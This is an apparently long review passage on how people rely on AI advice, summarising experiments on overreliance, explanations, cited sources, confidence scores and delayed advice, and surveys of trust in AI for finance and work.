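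Payment changed how people used the chatbot. In experiment 3, unpaid participants consulted it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, and paid participants on 4.53. Accuracy rose from 11% to 16% with payment. In experiment 4, where participants could not avoid the advice, payment doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, so paid participants must have overridden more of it. Still, by the averages in experiment 3, a paid participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the chatbot, about 3 cents without it, and nothing by declining every question.

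Relying on the chatbot seems more reasonable than Marcoccia and colleagues allow. They argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But a person who has forgotten the turtle cannot tell from an answer about its colour that the answer is wrong, so she has to rely on what she knows about chatbots in general. When the researchers put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. A participant who expected a chatbot to know such things was therefore reasoning fairly well, but happened to be using a weak one. Hullman and colleagues raised the same difficulty about studies of bias in general. The experiments still show that having an answer at hand makes people much less willing to say they don't know.

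Because the advice in these experiments was always wrong, a participant who rejected all of it would appear to judge it perfectly. The experiments can therefore measure overreliance, but they cannot show whether people would tell good advice from bad.

The drop in accuracy also does not carry over to ordinary use. People gave about two thirds fewer right answers with the chatbot than they would have without it. As a rough model, suppose they followed it on two thirds of the questions and did as well as usual on the rest. If they had treated a chatbot that is right 80% of the time in the same way, they would have got about 62% right, more than double their score without it. The chatbot would then do harm only on the questions it got wrong, where people would answer confidently instead of admitting they did not know. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unknown whether people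 would say "I don't know" as rarely with a chatbot that is usually right. Their study also used only one kind of question and small sums of money.

Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right, which is closer to ordinary conditions. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, according to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing website. As Marcoccia and colleagues describe the results, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer.

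### When the advice contradicts an answer already given

People can become less confident in their judgments after seeing AI advice that conflicts with them. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Soleimanof and Neufeld in which 440 people played a money-sharing game. After a short conversation, each participant predicted how much the other player had given them, rated their own confidence, and then saw an estimate labelled as AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's prediction. Confidence fell afterwards, and it fell more among people who rejected the estimate, some of whom kept their answer but were less sure of it.

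The results may differ from those of the film quiz because Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to a number, which the advice then contradicted. Many people in the film quiz probably had no answer for the chatbot to contradict. Marcoccia and colleagues describe their participants as becoming more confident after conflicting advice, but they never asked for a first answer, so they cannot say how often the advice conflicted with what people thought. In the money-sharing experiment, every participant saw advice, so part of the fall in confidence could come from being asked twice.

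Its most useful result is that, among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The gap was smaller where confidence was a poor guide. When advice gives no sign of its quality, people who know when they are likely to be wrong can at least be selective about when to listen, which is roughly what appropriate reliance needs. But the estimates were scripted, so the experiment cannot show that selective listening would have helped with a real system.

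### Advice that is right half the time

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people looked at 40 real faces and 40 made by AI, and judged which were which. They saw a verdict beside each face, supposedly from either people or AI, and these verdicts were right exactly half the time.

The guidance was no better than a coin toss, as in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. The more accurate people are on their own, the more accuracy they lose by following it. Someone who would judge 70% of the faces correctly alone drops to about 63% if they adopt the guidance on a random third of the faces.

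Pearson and colleagues found that, among people given guidance labelled as AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. General trust in humans made no such difference among people given guidance labelled as human. The researchers suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people.

Their evidence for "uniquely" is weak. The researchers assigned the labels participants saw but not their attitudes, and people who like AI may differ in other ways that affect how well they judge faces. The two attitude measures also cover different things. General trust in humans has little bearing on whether someone would trust an anonymous person's verdict on a photograph, whereas an attitude to AI bears directly on a verdict labelled as coming from AI. The result does support a link between a favourable general attitude to AI and worse decisions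 when the advice is worthless. Similarly, in the hotel-review experiment, participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of its wrong advice.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants could work out the right answer themselves. People in the previous two experiments had little to help them tell good advice from bad. Participants in this study chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so nobody had a financial reason to pick the worse one. Even so, bad advice was not visibly less effective than good advice. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points.

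The two figures do not show that bad advice has a stronger effect than good advice, because the room for improvement depends on how many people choose well unaided. When a chatbot argues for a fund as well as recommending it, the arguments may be what persuades people. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund moved people in the same direction, but significantly less.

Some participants used a "bank AI" and learned that the bank could profit from their choice. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), this did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. The result is slightly surprising because *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes a retirement investment task in which people's use of AI advice depended on how much they trusted the firm behind it and how expert they thought it was. Perhaps a disclosed conflict of interest does not lower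 people's opinion of a bank very much, or perhaps they stop thinking about the bank once they are talking to the chatbot.

### Preferring one adviser and following another

People who say they prefer a human financial adviser may still follow an AI just as closely. Testing this requires measuring preference and behaviour in the same people, as Musso and Kappes (2023) did in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, with two experiments of 138 and 578 participants. Participants first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human adviser). They then played an investment game for real money, with 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round, they chose an amount to invest, saw advice from a human or an AI, and chose again.

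In the first experiment the average preference was 56.78, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so participants moved a little less than halfway towards the adviser's recommendation, whether it came from the AI or the human. The second experiment gave the same results. But people with strong preferences gave more weight to advice from the adviser they preferred. People's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between the two sources did.

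This gap is easy to overinterpret. A preference only seven points from indifference on a hundred-point scale should produce only a small difference in behaviour, which an experiment can easily miss. Musso and Kappes suggest what may be a better explanation. People compare the two advisers when asked which they prefer, but someone given a single piece of advice has nothing to compare it with and only has to decide whether it is useful.

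Roberts, in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, used a similar task and got a different result. Overall, the 384 participants gave more weight to investment advice when it appeared to come from a human, but closer analysis found this preference only when the advice was to invest less than the participant had planned. Roberts had not predicted this pattern, and an unplanned result in a subgroup needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it holds, a single average over all the advice could hide a preference that appears only in some decisions.

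People can also trust an adviser more without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a decision about donating real money after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. The chat records partly supported the favourable ratings, since the chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

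Neither AI advice nor human advice affected donations in Cheung's experiment, so the result is better evidence about giving than about AI. How much to donate depends on what a person cares about, and a convincing adviser may have little to add. Greubel and colleagues' chatbots, by contrast, argued about which of two funds was better, a question with a correct answer. Since no donation was the right one, nobody can say whether Cheung's participants relied on the advice appropriately.

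The strength of people's reliance on advice is also hard to compare between kinds of task. Marcoccia and colleagues call their participants' deference striking because people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, but that figure comes from experiments with numerical estimates, where people can compromise. People deciding whether a turtle is green or red can't compromise in this way, and those with no idea of the colour have no initial answer to defend.

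### What people say about trusting and checking AI

Most surveys show that people prefer human advisers to AI. In one study in *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), 283 people rated their preference between a human and AI on ten topics, using the same kind of scale as Musso and Kappes. The average was 62.87, on the human side. They leaned towards AI only for technology and software, and their preference for a human was strongest for dating. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* reports a Gallup survey in which 79% of Americans had confidence in financial advisers and less than 30% trusted AI for financial guidance.

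Other surveys find much more trust. Actuarial Post's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports research by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, on people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. It found that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. The British respondents were younger and already interested in investing. They were also judging AI alongside television and influencers, which are easier competition than a professional adviser. Figures for how many people "trust AI" mean little unless we know what people were asked to trust it with and what it was compared with.

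Use of AI has grown despite these doubts. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, cites Pew Research Center findings that more US adults expect AI to affect them badly than well, yet half of US adults now use a chatbot and a quarter use one daily. The article suggests that the critics and the users may overlap. People can dislike what AI may do to society and still find it handy, and neither attitude shows what they do with a particular answer.

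Questions about checking AI advice come closer to measuring this. InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* reports that 51% of the investors who used AI said they relied on it for research and analysis, and nearly a quarter used it as a second opinion before deciding. Of all the American respondents, 38% said their ideal was for AI to produce ideas or analysis and a financial adviser to validate them. That is a sensible way to catch bad advice, but people may not do what they describe as ideal.

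The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Fewer than half were willing to trust AI, but about two thirds used it regularly. Among employees who used AI at work, about two thirds said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI.

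Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 real examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers reported less critical thinking about a task when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do it, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. Trust may make people careless, but people may also be confident in the AI because the task is easy, in which case checking less is reasonable.

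Surveys cannot show whether people rely on AI appropriately or too much, because they do not record whether the output was right. Two workers who skip checking a summary give the same answer on the questionnaire, even if one saved time because the summary was correct and the other overrelied on a wrong one. Workers can report only the mistakes they noticed, so the people who check least may also report the fewest errors. Those who say they check may only be rereading the answer to see if it sounds right.

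People may also misjudge how much advice influences them. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underrated their automated aid but still often followed its wrong instructions, so a questionnaire alone would have made them seem mildly sceptical.

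## Experiments that add explanations to AI advice

Researchers who add an explanation to AI advice hope that it will show how the AI reached its answer, and that people will read it, notice any bad reasoning and reject the advice. Suppose a heat map is brightest over a metal label at the edge of a mammogram. The radiologist knows the label can't be a tumour, so she ignores the AI's advice.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar case in medicine, in which a model predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts who inspected the model saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, and suspected that it had learned a spurious pattern. But these experts examined how the whole model worked, while most people who use AI advice see the reasons for one recommendation at a time, when they have a decision to make.

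### When people and AI are equally accurate

By 2021, researchers had published several experiments in which people decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues noted that the AI alone had usually been more accurate still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87.0%. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, they become more accurate simply by following its advice more often.

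Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which following the AI would not be enough. Crowd workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right, close to what people had scored alone in trial runs. Participants who classified reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI. Each group had about 100 people.

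One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, in one of four displays:

- the recommendation and confidence only
- the same, with an explanation of the recommended answer (highlighted words in a review, or a short written argument for a test question)
- the same, with explanations of the AI's two most likely answers
- an adaptive display, which explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low

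People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in all three tasks, so the experiment found synergy. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's confidence 89%. People who also saw highlighted words scored 88%, and no explanation improved results significantly over the confidence figure alone in any task. Having one of the researchers pick the highlights instead of software did not help significantly either.

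These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted more of its advice in both cases.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its recommended answer were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they could see the AI get easy reviews wrong and stop following its advice. One reported doing so after two wrong answers. But people who saw only the AI's confidence got the same feedback, so feedback alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps highlighting the wrong words made the AI's obvious mistakes even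 easier to notice.

The confidence figure was also hard to improve on. In each set of reviews, the AI was correct on 24 of the 25 where it was more confident and 18 of the 25 where it was less confident, so participants could already use the figure to see where to be careful. The adaptive display made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they were no more accurate overall. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one, and they have no reason to doubt its mistakes when it is confident.

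Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. When the researchers asked how they had used the AI's information, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check its reasoning. Another 9% used the highlighted words to read faster. Some people may have checked without saying so, but with so few reporting it, it looks doubtful that people will inspect the AI's reasoning as hoped.

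### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task or an explanation against what they stand to gain, and often decide that it isn't worth it. They reject the view that overreliance is an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. They tested their argument by having participants look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. By varying the effort and the potential gain, they found conditions in which explanations reduced overreliance.

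A maze example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a right answer earns 20 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five. A participant who solves every maze herself earns an average of 4 cents more per maze than someone who always accepts the advice. If she would give up 6 cents to avoid solving a maze, she does better to accept the advice. Now suppose the AI draws its route, and she would give up only 1 cent to avoid tracing it. She can trace every route and solve only the mazes where the line runs into a wall. She would give up an average of 2.2 cents per maze to avoid this effort, but it still earns her 4 cents more than always accepting the advice, so she does better to check.

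The same calculation shows why people check a better AI less. If the AI were wrong only once in 50 mazes, tracing every route would gain her 0.4 cents per maze and cost her more than 1 cent. Her best choice would again be to accept the advice unchecked, and she would overrely on it every time it was wrong.

Explanations can also make people less inclined to check the AI's advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found this in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, a study of 200 people who sorted items by price. Explanations were directly associated with fewer cases in which someone abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also made people see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the decision, and people who saw it that way abandoned right answers more often. Opposing effects like these could explain why many experiments find little change overall. The evidence for them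 is partly correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured the attitudes.

### Explanations that allow checking

An explanation that takes little effort to check is of no use if nothing in it could reveal a mistake. Fok (2023) argues in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, regardless of whether they make its reasoning understandable. A route drawn through a maze allows this, since anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

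Explanations can also help readers catch wrong answers to some factual questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In one version, the AI wrongly answered yes, and its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. Two thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, so the explanation contradicts the answer. A reader can see this with some arithmetic, and the figures would have to be very inaccurate for the answer to be right.

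In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), participants predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a course. One student is 17, studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class, has two absences and wants to go to university. An AI might predict a pass and explain that regular study and no past failures make a pass likely. These reasons would match the student's details even if the student had failed and the prediction was wrong. The reader can check the facts in the explanation, but not whether they lead to the predicted result.

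A mammogram falls somewhere in between. If the software marks a shadow that the radiologist overlooked, she can look again and confirm that something is there, but she needs a biopsy to confirm that it is cancer. Fok argues that for most tasks, no form of explanation makes the AI's advice easy to verify. If so, improving explanations can help only to a limited extent.

### Adding sources and evidence

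Kim and colleagues' full experiment shows how often people check an AI's answers when they can. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which got half of them right. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta's answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

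| Shown with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Sources on their own made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When Theta gave an answer with neither, participants accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones, probably because the truth was surprising and the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Participants accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they saw sources.

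The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and people who saw only sources had the highest overall accuracy, 52.6%, compared with 47.7% for those who saw only explanations. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 72% with explanations alone and about 69% with sources alone. Explanations therefore look more helpful when the AI is more accurate, even though people still miss more of its mistakes with explanations than without them.

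Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer, including the one about Brazil. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped, although they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Participants still accepted most of the answers that their explanations contradicted, so giving people a way to check an answer does not ensure that they check it. One possible reason, based on Vasconcelos and Jörke's account, is that Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount, which gave participants no financial reason to be careful.

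Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right and those who did not got 24.2%, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Some participants took a lack of links as a warning sign. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

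More people read the evidence when it is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty, and participants could click to open two pieces of evidence. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some saw neither. They all then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Overall, 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim.

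Participants used 73.4% of the AI's right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. The AI's stated certainty can't explain this, because the researchers balanced it between right and wrong verdicts. Neither kind of explanation measurably changed how often people used the verdicts, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is available. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without the evidence. Rejecting a verdict was also easier than usual, because participants could ask for more research without giving an answer of their own.

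Explanations reduced how much evidence people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. This saves time if the explanation is accurate, but readers may never find out that an explanation has left out a document that contradicts it.

When Warren and colleagues tried out their experiment, they first asked people whether each claim was true. Participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them consider the AI's verdict. People may not need the AI's advice when the evidence is short and clear enough to settle a question.

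### Predictions that people cannot check on the spot

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, participants had to make predictions without evidence that could establish the right answer. The 320 participants judged 20 cases each, predicting either students' results or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. They saw the AI's prediction alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and they learned the right answer after each case.

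Participants' accuracy did not differ measurably between the four displays. They followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but extremely persuasive explanations did not increase this further. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the extremely persuasive ones unconvincing, which is understandable given their exaggerated and manipulative language. An additional analysis indicated that participants followed more wrong predictions as well as more right ones, and that the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. This would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make them more accurate.

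Many buyers can form their own opinion of a used car's price. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices in 16 used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs and technical details of each car. The AI used both, and its verdict was correct for 75% of the cars. Some people saw only this overall verdict, while others also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone. Half of each group also got written explanations.

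| Verdicts shown | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points when people saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. The combined improvement was statistically significant. But people did not get better at catching the AI's mistakes. They overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose because people followed correct advice more often, in 74.6% of cases with explanations compared with 69.9% without.

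Much of the improvement would have occurred even if the explanations had only made people follow more advice, regardless of its quality. Participants who saw explanations followed about 4 percentage points more of the advice. Following that much more advice at random, from an AI that is right 75% of the time, would raise accuracy by about 2 points, and the average gain was 2.9 points. Every group scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

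The separate verdicts had a clearer drawback, because people who saw them overruled 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for people who did not. The verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed with each other, which participants seem to have taken as a sign that the AI was right. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Outside such an experiment, two assessments that agree are often more likely to be right, so participants may have been applying a usually sensible rule.

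### Written explanations and probabilities

An AI can show its estimated probability for each possible answer instead of giving reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions from a law school admission test and on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing picture in a grid of shapes. All participants were university students in science and technology subjects.

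A small initial experiment separated the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's answer. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles alone, answered again after seeing the AI's answer, and answered a third time after seeing a written explanation or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed with the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation.

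In a larger experiment on visual puzzles, 100 students worked in five groups of 20, one of them without AI. The AI was wrong about four of the ten puzzles, so each group with AI had only 80 cases in which a student could correct an error. Students who saw written explanations found the right answer in about 13 of these cases (16.2%), and students who saw probabilities did so in 30 (37.5%). The differences between the four groups with AI were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the displays had no effect, differences at least this large would occur in about one in 18 such experiments.

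Another weakness of the comparison is that the written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came with answers from a specialised puzzle-solving model. One model's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. In the revised version of August 2026, Cohen and colleagues say only that probabilities had an advantage in their sample. They claim no significant benefit on the visual puzzles from adding anything to the AI's answer.

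The students may not have used all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% under a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was clearly ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so a study with a new group would have to confirm it.

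The result was very different for the law school questions. The 80 students were divided into four groups of 20. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and about 60% of them were correct.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
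| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's own explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as supporters of explanations had hoped. They were significantly more accurate overall than every other group. A plausible reason is that readers can check an argument about a text against the text itself. Probabilities were a poor guide here because ChatGPT-5 often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers.

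It is less clear why the expert explanations helped so much less. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where explanations had not improved accuracy on the same kind of question either. The expert explanations were at most two sentences long, and a reader may need a fuller argument to find the flaw in it.

The result needs repeating with more people. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which is unlikely for two different measures, so one is probably a mistake. The students with AI explanations did better than the AI, but the experiment can't show synergy because no group answered the law school questions without AI.

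### Why a plausible explanation may not be faithful

An explanation that helps people find the right answer may not be faithful to how the AI reached its own. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to the reader) and utility (whether it helps the reader with their task). Readers can judge plausibility from the text, but they usually have no way to judge faithfulness.

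In several of the experiments, the explanations were very unlikely to describe how the AI had reached its answer. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and used both explanations. For the law school questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, while a separate model chose the answers. Marusich and colleagues asked the AI for a prediction first and an explanation afterwards. When they asked for a different style, the wording of the explanation changed, but the prediction stayed the same in 111 of 116 cases. These experiments show how people respond to arguments for an answer, but they provide much less evidence about what would happen if people could see how the AI had actually reached it.

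Some explanations are more closely tied to the model's behavior. To make their heat maps, Cohen and colleagues had software cover a small square of the puzzle, measure how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed, then move the square and repeat. Areas appeared bright if covering them changed the score a lot. The map therefore shows where the model was sensitive, but not why. It can also miss areas that matter only in combination. Sun describes a similar problem with highlighted words, since a name in a claim may matter only because the same name appears in the evidence.

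Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but those steps can leave out what decided the answer. Suppose a radiologist asks a model about a mass and mentions that a senior colleague thinks it is benign. The model answers "benign" and cites the mass's smooth edge. A researcher can delete the remark and run the model again. If the answer changes to "malignant", the remark made the difference, and reasoning that never mentioned it was not faithful. If the answer stays the same, the researcher has ruled out one hidden influence but has not shown that the smooth edge decided the answer. Faithfulness is hard to measure, and part of Sun's thesis examines whether the existing measures for written reasoning are reliable.

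People often assume that AI explanations are faithful. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its responses. Nine thought that the responses at least partly described how the system had reached its answers, especially when a response included sources or step-by-step working. Three who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

This assumption does little harm if the reader only wants to know whether one answer is right and can check it. She can tell from the population figures that the answer about Brazil is wrong, however the model arrived at it. The assumption does more harm when the reader uses the explanation to judge the system. Suppose the software's explanation is that a mass has an irregular edge, and the radiologist looks and agrees. She may conclude that the software is good at reading edges. If it was responding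 to a flaw in the images from one machine, she has checked the stated reason correctly but learned nothing about when the software will fail. The experts discovered the problem with asthma because they could see what the model had actually learned. A more plausible explanation might have hidden the problem from them.

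## Experiments with other ways of presenting AI advice

Besides explaining the advice, designers can change when it appears, how certain it looks, and whether the person who first judged the case sees it. Researchers have tried such changes mainly to stop people from accepting wrong advice. The changes usually also make people accept less of the right advice or take longer to decide.

### Asking people to judge first

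People who see the AI's answer together with the case may never form their own view. Cognitive forcing functions are display features that make people think before they accept advice, for example by withholding it until they have answered, making them wait, or showing it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with people making choices about nutrition. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations straight away. However, Buçinca and colleagues reported the designs' results together, so it is unclear whether showing explanations on request worked by itself.

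Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs, though participants didn't know this. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict beside the faces for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for only about 27% of those pairs. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse with advice on request, because they often didn't see it. When the AI was wrong, they did somewhat better, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

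People who asked for the verdict followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. In the second experiment, participants always saw the verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. Those who asked for the score followed the verdict less often. People seem to ask for advice when they are undecided and for details when they already doubt the advice.

In the third experiment, 86 people first answered alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. The table compares this design with showing the verdict beside the faces from the start.

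| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict on the screen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its verdict | – | 1.92% |
| All wrong decisions | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The first experiment gives some support for this. In the third, the final decisions showed the opposite pattern. They went against fewer of the AI's correct verdicts and matched more of its mistakes (2.82% of decisions compared with 2.12%). Participants were less likely to follow the verdicts they saw, but they saw only verdicts they had already disagreed with. When a participant and the AI made the same mistake, nothing on the screen prompted the participant to reconsider.

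Participants handled the disagreements fairly well. They switched in 59% of the cases where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, a much wider gap than in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. About 88% of their first answers and 93.17% of their final ones were correct, the latter slightly better than the AI alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of showing the verdict.

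### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score is calibrated if the AI is right as often as the score implies, so nine times in ten when it shows 90%. A person can use a calibrated score to decide when to defer to the AI. Suppose a radiologist is right about 75% of images, whatever the software's score. The software shows a calibrated score of 90% for 100 images and 60% for another 100. The radiologist and the software would each get 150 of the 200 right alone. If she follows the software on the first 100 and her own judgment on the other 100, she gets 90 + 75, or 165, right.

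Now suppose the software is overconfident and shows 95% and 85% for the same images. If she takes the scores at face value, she follows the software every time and is back to 150. The scores still separate the two groups of images, though, so she could recover the lost 15 by learning to trust her own judgment when the score is 85%. A score of 75% on every image would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help her, because it wouldn't separate the two groups.

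People can learn to make this correction, at least under good conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Over 50 trials, people with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, while people with a well-calibrated AI improved from 62% to 86%.

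A quarter of the participants had an AI that was right more often when it was less confident. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never learned to use the confidence scores, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The successful groups had help that people at work often lack. They found out the correct answer within seconds, and the scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time.

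Confidence scores are more dangerous when they mislead only some of the time, because people then can't learn a fixed correction. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. In a two-step procedure, participants saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI got ten puzzles right. Its label was accurate for eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), misleading for seven, and medium for the other five.

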